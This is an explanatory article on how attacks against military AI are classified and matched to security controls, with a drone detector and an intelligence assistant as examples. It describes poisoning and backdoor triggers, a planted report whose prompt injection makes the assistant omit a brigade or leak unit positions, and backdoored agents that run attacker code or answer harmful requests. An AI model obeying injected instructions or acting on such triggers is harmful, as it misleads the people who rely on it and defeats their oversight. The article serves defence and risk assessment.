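# Taxonomies of attacks on military AI systems and the security controls matched to them

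## What an attack taxonomy is, and what differs in military systems

An attack taxonomy for artificial intelligence (AI) is a sorted catalogue of the ways an adversary can make an AI system fail or turn it against its owner. Defence organisations keep such catalogues so that the people who build and approve a military system can match each known attack with a safeguard. This matching is fairly new. In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) described a working group of the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies, and judged that researchers had not yet sufficiently investigated how to map the risks of attack to defences. The department issued a guide that attempts this mapping in July 2024. The second version is the *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025).

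### The parts of an AI system

At the centre of an AI system stands a model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. In training, a program runs examples through the model and shifts the weights a little each time, so that the answers come closer to the wanted ones. Nobody writes down the rule by which the finished model tells a tank from a lorry. The rule, so far as there is one, lies in the weights, and an engineer cannot read weights the way she reads code. Engineers call the use of a trained model on new input inference. (An "inference attack" is something else: deducing a secret from a model's answers, for instance whether a given photograph was in the training data.)

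The infrastructure layer consists of the computers, networks and software that host the model. DoD likens it to a "security wrapper" that supplies computing power and watches for intrusions. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-security laboratory, uses a finer division into learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. The last three belong to the infrastructure layer. Data are harder to place because training data shape the model but are stored on the infrastructure, so the team responsible for each can easily assume that the other protects them.

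Two invented systems serve as examples. The first, the detector, is a model that runs on a computer board inside a small surveillance drone. It draws a box around each vehicle it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score. An operator on the ground sees the boxes whenever the radio link allows. A contractor trained the detector on labelled aerial photographs and retrains it every few months with pictures from recent flights.

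The assistant is a language model that runs on servers inside a classified network. It answers analysts' questions by searching an archive of intelligence reports. It can also use tools to query a database of unit positions, draft requests for new surveillance and send messages to colleagues. These tools make it an agent, a language model that takes actions over several steps. Some of the reports quote intercepted messages and captured documents, so the assistant reads some text written by the enemy.

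### From threat to residual risk

The glossary entry *Cyber Threat*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit, and an attack is the deliberate exploitation of that weakness. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that an organisation must put in place and an assessor can check.

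Suppose that the detector's training photographs are stored on the contractor's server. The threat is a foreign intelligence service that wants the detector to miss its country's armour. The vulnerability is that any employee can change a label without leaving a trace, and the attack occurs when somebody relabels photographs of four hundred tanks as lorries. As a control, the contractor could log every change and require a second person's approval. NIST defines risk by the potential impact of a threat and the likelihood that it occurs, and the approval rule lowers the likelihood. Two employees acting together could still relabel the photographs. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is called residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

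Publications differ on whether to include accidents alongside attacks. DoD's list of threats to deployed models includes data poisoning (corrupting training data to change what a model learns) as well as bias, configuration errors and drift (the loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from the training data). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. One list may therefore be longer than another only because it includes accidents.

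Security officers sort harm by which of three aims it undermines. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, integrity means that nobody alters it improperly, and availability means that people can get it reliably and in time. An enemy who copies the detector's weights breaches confidentiality. Flooding the assistant with requests until the analysts give up is a breach of availability. DoD considers confidentiality and integrity to often be the primary aims for AI, and adds availability because troops may depend on timely answers.

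Integrity has a slightly broader meaning when a model is involved. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation by its result, so an attack counts if it forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives". By this definition, a tank crew violates integrity if it paints a pattern on the turret that makes the detector miss the tank, even though nobody has tampered with a stored file and the camera has recorded the scene accurately. Vassilev and colleagues also use "privacy" where older taxonomies use "confidentiality", and include under it the theft of details about the model itself.

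### Lists, taxonomies, catalogues and overlays

A plain list only names dangers. DoD gives one for the infrastructure on which teams develop models: unauthorized access, injection attacks, data access attacks, evasion attacks and attacks that infer whether particular data were in the training set. The list works as a reminder, but its entries overlap. An intruder who copies the training photographs, for example, has both gained unauthorized access and carried out a data access attack. Nobody could tell from the list, either, whether a sixth entry is missing.

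A taxonomy divides attacks into classes by a stated rule, such as the stage of the system's life at which the attacker acts. Two readers who apply the rule should put a new attack in the same class, and they can see when a class is empty. NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, is a taxonomy of this kind.

Each class contains techniques, which are specific ways of carrying out an attack. For example, planting altered pictures in a public collection from which the contractor downloads is a technique within the class of training-data corruption. A knowledge base organises techniques for look-up. One example is MITRE ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains and on which the Defense Department's guide relies heavily.

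Control catalogues list safeguards rather than attacks. The main American one is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. Each control has a code made up of letters for its family and a number. For example, SI-10 is information input validation, in the system and information integrity family. The catalogue covers all kinds of information systems, so SI-10 applies to both a payroll form and a camera feed.

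That generality is why overlays exist. An organisation starts from a baseline, which is a standard set of controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. According to NIST's glossary entry *overlay*, the result may be more or less stringent than the baseline, and many systems can share one overlay. NIST is drafting a series of overlays for AI, with separate proposals for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and developers, so the detector and the assistant would come under different overlays. The project's page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers the same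 technologies and agencies need not revise older documents, so American material on the subject will use both terms for some time.

To join attacks to safeguards, an organisation needs one more document, a mapping: a table that states which controls answer which attacks.

### Would the attack exist without the model?

Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether the attack would still exist if programmers replaced the model with ordinary hand-written code for the same job. If it would, it is not specific to AI.

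An intruder might steal an engineer's password, log in to the contractor's server and relabel tanks as lorries. The theft and the login could happen without the model, since thieves steal passwords from every sort of organisation. The relabelling would be pointless without a model, because hand-written code has no training set. (The intruder could edit the code itself, but a reviewer can read a changed line, whereas poisoning a detector leaves only slightly different weights to inspect.) The test therefore divides the incident into two parts, and it works best when applied to single steps. Ordinary access control addresses the login, but to deal with the poisoning, the contractor has to know where each label came from.

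Malicious code inside a model file is mostly a conventional software attack, even though it arrives in an AI model. Developers often download ready-trained models from public repositories, and some file formats allow a file to run commands on the computer that opens it. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on the repository Hugging Face in early 2024, and of more a year later that exploited the same weakness. The damage happens when the file opens, before the model makes any predictions. Ordinary software packages carry the same danger. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a counterfeit of a component that PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, depends on, and the counterfeit collected files from users' machines. What AI practice adds is the model file as a carrier, and perhaps some carelessness, because people treat the file as data when it can act as a program.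 A backdoor, by contrast, is an attack on the AI itself, because the model's weights hold hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, and a virus scanner has no malicious code to find.

Jamming the drone's camera with a bright light is clearly not specific to AI, because hand-written code or a person watching the screen would see nothing either. The painted turret is harder to classify. Camouflage is older than computers and would fool hand-written rules too, but the attacker finds this pattern by searching for a change that exploits the model's learned statistics while a person still plainly sees a tank. Evasion, which means altering an input so that a deployed model misjudges it, therefore counts as an attack on AI, though less clearly than poisoning does.

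The test sorts attacks by kind, not by likelihood. Smith and Ingram argue that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature, if the attacker already has access. They add that AI gives intruders new aims, such as slowing a system down or flooding its users with false alarms. Access is hard to get on an isolated military network, and a tank crew using paint to mislead an AI system doesn't need it. Still, a defence catalogue limited to AI-specific attacks would omit some of the easiest ones, unless it referred to another catalogue that covers them.

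### What defence changes

The opponent may be a state, whose intelligence service can spend years placing an employee with a contractor. DoD requires its organisations to manage risks in what they buy that include foreign intelligence collection, supply chain exploitation and reverse engineering. The opponent also supplies much of the input. A bank's fraud model processes data mostly from honest customers, while the detector looks for vehicles whose crews have good reason to deceive it. The assistant reads captured documents, and an enemy who knows this can plant one that contains a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in text that a language model treats as commands.

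Armies lose equipment, and a drone that comes down on the enemy's side of the front has its detector's weights on board. Smith and Ingram cite research in which attackers with physical access to a graphics processor extracted an entire model by reading unencrypted traffic between the processor and the rest of the computer. Anyone who recovers the detector that way can test paint patterns on an exact copy for as long as they like. DoD wants its organisations to account for weights, data and test results when they dispose of a system, but they cannot apply a disposal procedure to a machine they no longer have.

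When the drone is out of radio contact, it cannot report odd behaviour or receive a repaired model. DoD calls the ability to monitor AI systems "of utmost importance", but in certain cases it lets officials accept the risk of going without it if they justify the decision in writing. Engineers also usually shrink a model to fit a small onboard computer, for example by rounding 32-bit weights to 8 bits. Smith and Ingram cite studies in which artefacts of this compression triggered harmful behaviour, so a detector could pass every test on the contractor's machines and misbehave only on the aircraft.

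With the assistant, the problem is more often keeping information secret. A language model may show users information above their clearance, and *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article in a defence journal, notes that this can happen without any malice on the user's part. DoD also asks planners to consider aggregation, the risk that items of little sensitivity reveal something sensitive when combined, which matters here because the assistant's purpose is to combine reports.

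Errors in military AI systems can kill people. The same article describes a US Army Research Laboratory demonstration in which stickers on vehicles prevented AI systems from identifying them as military targets, in both urban and forest settings. An identification error carries through to tracking, targeting and engaging. An overlooked tank may fire on the troops who relied on the drone, and a bus mislabeled as a tank may draw a strike. Hospitals and carmakers also run systems whose errors can kill people, but they seldom face an opponent who is trying to cause those errors.

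Finally, military systems need formal approval to operate, which a company putting a chatbot on its website usually does not. Under DoD policy, no system may begin operating until a senior "authorizing official" formally accepts the residual risk. The infrastructure layer that hosts a model needs this authorization to operate, but the model does not get its own. The model's test results, purchase records and change history go into that layer's file. If a scan of the layer finds a serious flaw that nobody can fix before deployment, the official either refuses authorization or records why the system should go ahead and what risk remains.

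The official uses the catalogue to decide which evidence to ask for, so an attack missing from the catalogue will probably be missing from the file. The boundary between security and performance remains awkward, because DoD does not make authorizing officials responsible for a model's performance but wants performance figures to inform their decisions. If a detector misses a painted tank, that is both a security failure and a performance failure, and how much attention the official gives it may depend on which team reports it.

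## How attacks are sorted into classes

Attacks on AI can't be sorted by descent, as animals can, so whoever compiles a taxonomy has to choose a feature, such as the attacker's goal, and divide the attacks by it. A different feature would group the same attacks differently. An authorizing official who reviews a catalogue class by class therefore depends on the compiler's choice.

In a backdoor attack, a foreign intelligence service slips doctored photographs into the detector's training set, and from then on the detector labels any tank with a certain painted mark as a lorry. In a planted-report attack, the enemy lets troops capture a document containing a prompt injection. A clerk adds the document to the assistant's archive, and the hidden instructions tell the assistant to leave one enemy brigade out of its summaries.

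### Bases of division

Attacks can be sorted by lifecycle phase, that is, by the stage of the owner's project in which they occur. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, list phases from data collection through training, deployment and operation to incident response. They divide attacks this way because a defence can work in one phase and be useless in another. The division also suits a defence programme, where different teams, and often different companies, run the phases and each can have its own list. The planted report belongs to operation. The backdoor has no single phase, because the attacker corrupts the model in training but gains nothing until a marked tank drives under the drone. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the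 inputs to the finished model.

Attacks can also be sorted by the asset they target. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework for choosing controls, splits a system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure, network, computing power and storage), the AI platform (operating system and application software), the AI model, and the AI data. Sorting this way helps an assessor because controls attach to assets, and *SAFE-AI* notes that the guidance for a single control often differs between elements. The backdoor enters through the AI data and ends up in the model. The planted report is harder to place, because *SAFE-AI* defines AI data as data for training and tuning, and the assistant's archive is used for neither. One reader might file the attack under the environment, because the archive is storage, and another under the model, because the model follows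 the instructions.

Attacks can be sorted by goal, according to whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. The backdoor violates integrity, and so does the planted report if its instructions are to omit a brigade. If the enemy rewrites two sentences of the report so that the assistant sends unit positions to someone without clearance, the same technique violates confidentiality. If the instructions set the assistant on an endless search, the technique violates availability.

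Taxonomies also sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. An enemy who paints tanks to fool a drone's detector, then recovers that detector from a crashed drone, can move from black-box to nearly white-box within a day, even if the paint and tanks stay the same. The attacker's knowledge is therefore a poor basis for permanent classes, but it is useful for deciding how hard to test a system.

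Finally, a taxonomy can sort the steps of a campaign, rather than whole attacks, by tactic, as ATLAS does. A tactic is the attacker's immediate purpose at one step, such as scouting the target or gaining a lasting foothold.

### The NIST taxonomy

NIST AI 100-2 combines several of these bases in a fixed order. Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers as the detector does, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content as the assistant does. They then divide the attacks on each by the attacker's goal. Attacks on predictive systems have three possible goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Attacks on generative systems have a fourth, misuse enablement, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

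Vassilev and colleagues next classify attacks by the attacker's capabilities. In their diagram for predictive AI, each goal is the centre of a circle with capabilities around its rim, and lines connect each class of attack to the capabilities it requires. An attacker may control training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at test time or the source code of the learning program, or may have "query access", the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. The list also includes a "label limit", a restriction under which the attacker can plant pictures but cannot choose their labels. For generative AI they add control of resources, the outside material that a model reads while it runs. An enemy can gain this control by getting a document into the archive.

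This arrangement helps a defender because it ties each class to capabilities the defender can take away from an attacker. If nobody outside the contractor's team can add a photograph to the training data, attacks that depend on controlling that data become much harder. But Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can also insert a backdoor by altering source code, particularly when the owner has outsourced the training.

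Each class has an index number, but the taxonomy is not a simple tree. Integrity violations are NISTAML.02, evasion is .022 and backdoor poisoning is .023, so the middle digit seems to give the goal. But clean-label poisoning, .012, appears under both availability and integrity. Prompt injection, .018, appears under all four goals of the generative half. Indirect prompt injection, the planted report's class, has its own number, .015, and appears under three. Model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself, has three numbers, .011, .026 and .051. The last belongs to a fifth heading, supply chain attacks, which is a route into the system rather than a goal. Vassilev and colleagues say classes repeat because one technique can serve different goals. That is reasonable, but counting index numbers gives the wrong number of attacks.

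The backdoor's class also depends on how the intelligence service plants it. Planting photographs with false labels is backdoor poisoning, while planting photographs with correct labels is a clean-label backdoor (.021). Hiding the behaviour in a ready-trained model that the contractor downloads is model poisoning, even though the detector misses the same marked tank.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss mitigations alongside each class of attack, and the privacy classes show that the attacker's goal alone is not enough to choose a defence. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record from a program's output. It protects against membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training set) and against the reconstruction of records. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, in which the attacker works out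 a model's design and weights from its answers, because it protects only the training data. Several papers report that it also fails against attempts to learn general properties of the training set. All four attacks violate privacy, but an organisation that relied on differential privacy against all of them would leave its model's weights unprotected.

Owners can limit or monitor queries to hinder extraction, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around these measures. Foreign intelligence services usually have both the motivation and the resources. The researchers also describe most mitigations in the field as empirical, meaning that engineers adopt them because they seem to work, without proof that they do. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and someone still has to turn research methods into controls that an assessor can check.

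### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS organises attacks around the attacker's campaign. It follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older framework for ordinary intrusions, which public and private organisations use worldwide. The main ATLAS table has a column for each tactic, from reconnaissance to impact, and lists the techniques that serve it. A technique may appear in more than one column. Mitigations have separate entries that link to the techniques they address. Case studies describe an attack as a sequence of techniques, so a reader can see which steps made the rest possible. Kressel and colleagues describe the material as observed real-world attacks and demonstrations by security researchers and red teams, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission.

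Described this way, the backdoor attack is a chain of steps. The intelligence service finds out which server holds the photographs (reconnaissance) and logs in with a stolen password (initial access). It then plants its photographs, whose effect continues after the password stops working (persistence). Months later, a marked tank passes unnoticed (impact). The contractor has the best chance of stopping the attack at the password theft and the login, which NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover.

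Tactics and lifecycle phases both put events in order, but tactics follow the intruder's steps and phases follow the life of the AI system. A planted photograph, for example, comes early in the life of a detector but late in the intruder's work. Tactics help an officer on watch who has just found a stolen password and wants to know what the intruder will probably do next. Phases help a programme manager who wants to know what each contractor must have in place before training begins. NIST's arrangement suits an engineer deciding which kinds of attack to test a model against.

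| Basis of division | Backdoor in the detector | Planted report in the assistant's archive |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle phase | Training, then operation | Operation |
| Asset (Kressel and colleagues) | AI data, then AI model | Environment or AI model |
| Goal (Vassilev and colleagues) | Integrity | Integrity, privacy or availability, depending on the instructions |
| Capability (Vassilev and colleagues) | Control of training data and of later inputs | Control of outside resources |
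| Knowledge | Some of the training data, perhaps nothing about the model | Little or none |
| Tactic (one per step) | Reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, impact | Reconnaissance, execution, impact |

### From principles or from incidents

Taxonomies also differ in where their classes come from. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, derived theirs mainly from theory. They reasoned that in every attack somebody uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target and so achieves an unauthorised result. They listed 8 tools, 3 kinds of vulnerability, 11 actions, 7 targets and 5 results, and refined the terms using incident records from 1989 to 1997 held by the emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, where Longstaff worked.

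The scheme's 34 terms yield 8 × 3 × 11 × 7 × 5 = 9,240 combinations. Many make no sense, as Howard and Longstaff acknowledge. For example, nobody authenticates to a loose component. But because the scheme is built from theory, it also includes sensible combinations that no incident has yet matched. Defenders can use these to predict attacks, which they could not do with a list of past ones.

Its weakness is that the theory behind it becomes outdated. Relabelling training photographs fits well enough as a modification of data that corrupts information. The planted report has no obvious tool, because the enemy only writes prose that the victim's own software will read, without running a program or typing a command. *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII*, from CESNET, the operator of the Czech academic network, gives Howard and Longstaff's scheme as an example of a rigid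 taxonomy that cannot keep up with new types of incident.

Attacks can also be classified by working upwards from recorded incidents. Howard and Longstaff discuss a list of eight categories that Neumann and Parker built this way, including "masquerading", "pest programs" and "abuse through inaction". The list fits the records because it came from them, but people find it hard to remember, and it doesn't show how the categories relate to one another.

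Most compilers set some categories in advance and draw others from data. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, classified techniques using Neumann and Parker's categories, which they refined with data from a realistic intrusion experiment. They added a separate classification by result, based on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Vassilev and colleagues set attackers' goals and capabilities in advance but filled in the classes from the research literature, which by their count includes more than 11,000 papers since 2021. They chose the attacks that were most widely studied and currently effective. Their classes are therefore most detailed where academics have published most, and academics seldom get to experiment on fielded weapons. ATLAS depends on reports from victims and red teams, and a ministry that finds a foreign intelligence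 service inside its targeting system may well not disclose it.

### What makes a division good

Howard and Longstaff set out six criteria for a satisfactory taxonomy: its categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. They used these criteria to reject most earlier schemes, but expected any real taxonomy to fall short on some of them.

Categories are exclusive if no attack fits more than one. Plain lists of terms, such as DoD's list of infrastructure threats, do not meet this standard. Even when the terms do not overlap, a whole incident will often fit several categories because attackers combine methods. Classifying each step separately avoids much of this problem, which is one reason to prefer ATLAS's way of describing incidents.

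A category is unambiguous if its definition leaves no doubt about what belongs in it. Even with clear definitions, an attack on an AI system can be hard to classify because the facts may be missing. Suppose the detector misses a tank with an odd pattern on its turret. This is a backdoor attack if the enemy planted photographs in the training set beforehand, and evasion if the enemy found a pattern that fools an untouched model. The two look the same in the field, and an investigator could need weeks with the training set to tell them apart. Lindqvist and Jonsson classify attacks from the viewpoint of the system's owner, who in this case can at first record only the result. The distinction between backdoor and evasion still matters, because retraining on the same photographs could restore a backdoor.

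Broader classes make attacks easier to sort but make a taxonomy less useful. Howard and Longstaff found that many individual attacks fit neatly under corruption, leakage or denial of service, but that such broad groups give little insight.

An organisation can measure repeatability, the extent to which different people sort the same material the same way. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance. In this example, which uses invented numbers, two analysts, Adams and Brandt, each sort the same 100 incident reports by the attacker's goal, with exactly one class per report.

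| | Brandt: integrity | Brandt: privacy | Brandt: availability | Adams's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams: integrity | 40 | 12 | 3 | 55 |
| Adams: privacy | 8 | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| Adams: availability | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Brandt's total | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 reports, an observed agreement of 0.70. Now suppose that each had handed out the same totals at random. Both would have chosen integrity for 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the reports, privacy for 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 and availability for 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, which makes a chance agreement of 0.4025. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

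kappa = (0.70 − 0.4025) / (1 − 0.4025) ≈ 0.50

The analysts' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. In the table, 20 of the 30 disagreements are between integrity and privacy, so the definitions of those two classes need repair. For example, a prompt injection that makes the assistant send a false message containing real unit positions could cause such a disagreement. The organisation might add a rule, such as having the analyst record the most serious harm, and run the test again.

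Suppose next that the analysts sort the same reports by lifecycle stage. They agree on 36 as training and 56 as deployment, and they disagree on the other 8, with each analyst labeling 4 of them training and 4 deployment. Observed agreement is 0.92, chance agreement is 0.52 and kappa is 0.83. The same 92% agreement can mean very little if almost all the reports describe evasion attacks. Each analyst might label 94 of 100 reports evasion, with both choosing evasion for the same 90 and another class for the same 2. Chance alone would then produce agreement of about 0.89, and kappa would drop to 0.29. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two people who learned the same mistaken rule will agree perfectly.

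### One tree or several labels

In the strict sense, a taxonomy gives every item exactly one place. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) takes the classification of animals and plants as its model. If each branch of that tree is numbered, six numbers identify any species. There are strong practical reasons to use such a tree. Each incident is counted only once, so totals add up and a ministry can meaningfully say that 30% of last year's incidents were poisoning. Each class can have one responsible office, and new staff can learn the scheme from the top down.

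Chang and colleagues come close to this with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and they file each technique under a single objective. Direct prompt injection, in which the user types the instructions, comes under "goal hijacking". But they acknowledge that techniques often support several objectives or serve as steps in a longer attack. A team concerned only about data theft could test just the techniques listed under that objective and miss prompt injection, which can also be used to steal data from a language model.

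A taxonomy can instead let an attack carry as many labels as apply. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, which response teams use to describe incidents to one another, explicitly allows this. With overlapping labels, the class totals may add up to more than the number of incidents, as when 100 incidents produce 160 labels. Analysts also have more chances to disagree. Trusted Introducer strongly advises organisations to exchange only the main categories and to treat the more detailed column as examples, because using it between organisations would cause confusion.

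At least in a catalogue that matches attacks with controls, an attack that fits several classes is better listed under all of them. An assessor may then waste time checking the same safeguard twice, but this is less serious than listing an attack that also threatens secrecy only under integrity, where the person responsible for secrecy may never hear of it.

The labels should be sorted into separate dimensions, an idea taken from Lindqvist and Jonsson. Technique and result are two such dimensions, and a catalogue can add lifecycle phase and asset. The values within each dimension should be mutually exclusive where possible, so that an analyst can give one answer for each step of an attack and the organisation can compute a separate kappa for each dimension. Goal will sometimes need two values, in which case the analysts can answer yes or no for each. Each technique should also keep one permanent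 number wherever it appears. Techniques in ATLAS do, but model poisoning in NIST's index does not. The planted report would then be a single entry, with "operation" as its phase and whatever it instructed the assistant to do as its goal.

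## Attacks through training data and the supply chain, and their controls

An adversary can corrupt a model before anyone deploys it, through the training data, the training program, the finished weights or the file that carries them. DoD wants organisations to buy from trusted sources and control who can change any of these components. These precautions stop some of the attacks much better than others.

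### Three forms of poisoning

DoD divides poisoning into three forms. Data injection adds examples to the training set. Data manipulation changes examples or labels that are already there, as when an intruder relabels four hundred tanks as lorries. Logic corruption alters the learning process or the model itself, for instance by editing the contractor's training program so that it skips every picture of one type of tank. DoD calls all three "model poisoning", while Vassilev and colleagues use that term only for changes to the model itself, so two catalogues that both list the term may cover different attacks.

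An outsider can inject data by posting pictures on a website that the contractor downloads from. An attacker needs write access to the contractor's server to manipulate data, and access to the code or the training machines to corrupt the logic.

The contractor's change log and approval rule deal with manipulation but not injection, because injected pictures are already bad when they arrive. To deal with injection, the contractor needs a provenance record of where each picture came from, who labelled it and when. If a source turns out to be hostile, the contractor can then remove its pictures and retrain. DoD describes a similar document, the "data card", which covers how people collected, processed, used and secured a dataset. Code review is the control for logic corruption of the training program.

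### Backdoors in detectors

Poisoning can make a model worse, but a backdoor is more useful to an enemy because the model works normally until the trigger appears. *BadDet+* (2026), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, traces the field to an earlier study that defined four kinds of backdoor, in which the trigger can make a detector report an object that isn't there, mislabel one object, mislabel every object in the image, or miss an object.

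Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, tested the third kind of attack on military vehicle detection in *AutoDetect*. They collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small coloured patch into some of the training pictures, changed the labels there to "military truck", and trained two widely used detectors on the result. They then added the patch to test pictures and counted how often the detectors wrongly reported a truck. The table gives the best result for the newer detector at each level of poisoning. The F1 score combines missed and false detections on clean pictures, and 100 is perfect.

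| Share of training pictures poisoned | Highest attack success | F1 score in that run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

These results are fairly reassuring, because an attacker would have to control a large part of the dataset and the damage to normal performance would probably show up in acceptance tests. The detectors also mislabelled clean pictures as trucks, often at least as frequently as patched ones, so some of the measured success may come from bad labels in general rather than from the trigger. However, the dataset was small. Thirty per cent of the entire collection is fewer than 450 pictures, so we can't tell from this experiment whether an attacker needs 30% of any dataset or just a few hundred pictures.

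In the field, the trigger also has to work on a real vehicle, in changing light and from different angles. *BadDet+* cites a finding that artificial triggers transfer poorly to the physical world, for example on traffic signs. Other researchers have used natural objects, such as a basketball, and *DETOUR* (2026) reports that a real mug reliably set off a backdoor from different viewpoints. Older evidence is less favourable to the attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 backdoors that competition organisers planted in an image classifier. The four patch triggers worked 92% to 98% of the time, while the eight natural objects, such as a fork or a chair, worked only 18% to 43% of the time. Even a rate that low could be useful to a tank crew, and an everyday object in a training photograph attracts much less attention than a coloured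 square.

### How little poison a language model needs

Language models first learn from huge collections of public text, a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish text, so the difficulty of an attack depends partly on how much of it the attacker must supply. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

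Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets.

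They gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the outputs. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

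The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. In these tests, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack worked about as well as before. An organisation therefore can't count on diluting poisoned data by adding more clean data.

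The study tested models with up to 13 billion weights, so it does not support the claim by ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, that 250 documents suffice to backdoor a model "of any size". Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the result may not hold for more complex ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a related experiment further clean training slowly weakened the effect. They themselves placed the documents in the training sets. According to Anthropic, getting material into a developer's training data was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than producing enough of it.

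A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, answered two of these open questions. They poisoned only the pretraining data of three small models, then used a clean training process to turn the models into agents. When the trigger appeared, the agent downloaded and ran a program chosen by the attacker, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish. With poison making up 0.1% of the data, the largest model (4 billion weights) did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The smallest (0.6 billion weights) did so for 13.1%.

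Those figures are for a trigger made of ordinary text that occurs on the victim's own computer, such as a folder name. With a rare string that the attacker has to plant, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Counting one success in 32 attempts is generous to the attacker, although an agent in daily use gives them many attempts. The poison also came to about 100 million tokens, more than two hundred times the amount in the 250 documents. But some attacks on the largest model still succeeded when poison made up one part in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount that Souly and colleagues used.

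Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests and the clean one averaged 58.3%. This matters to armed forces because the Pentagon is adopting commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, according to ExecutiveGov. If the assistant is built on such a model, nobody in the ministry chose its pretraining text or can produce a provenance record for it.

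### Tampered weights and files that run code

An attacker who can reach a finished model does not need to poison its training data. Smith and Ingram cite two studies in which attackers change the weights directly. If someone altered the detector's file on the server from which the military downloads it, the contractor's records of photographs and labels would not reveal the change, because they would still be accurate and complete. The change would show up in the file's fingerprint, a short number that a program computes from every bit of the file and that changes if any bit does.

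Serialization attacks hide commands in the bytes a program writes when it saves a model. The malicious models on Hugging Face used Python's pickle format for this. Smith and Ingram describe another weakness, this one in Keras, a library for building models that lets developers store their own small functions in a model file. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode that blocks such code. For compatibility, however, the library still loads files from older versions without that protection, so an organisation with fully updated software can remain exposed.

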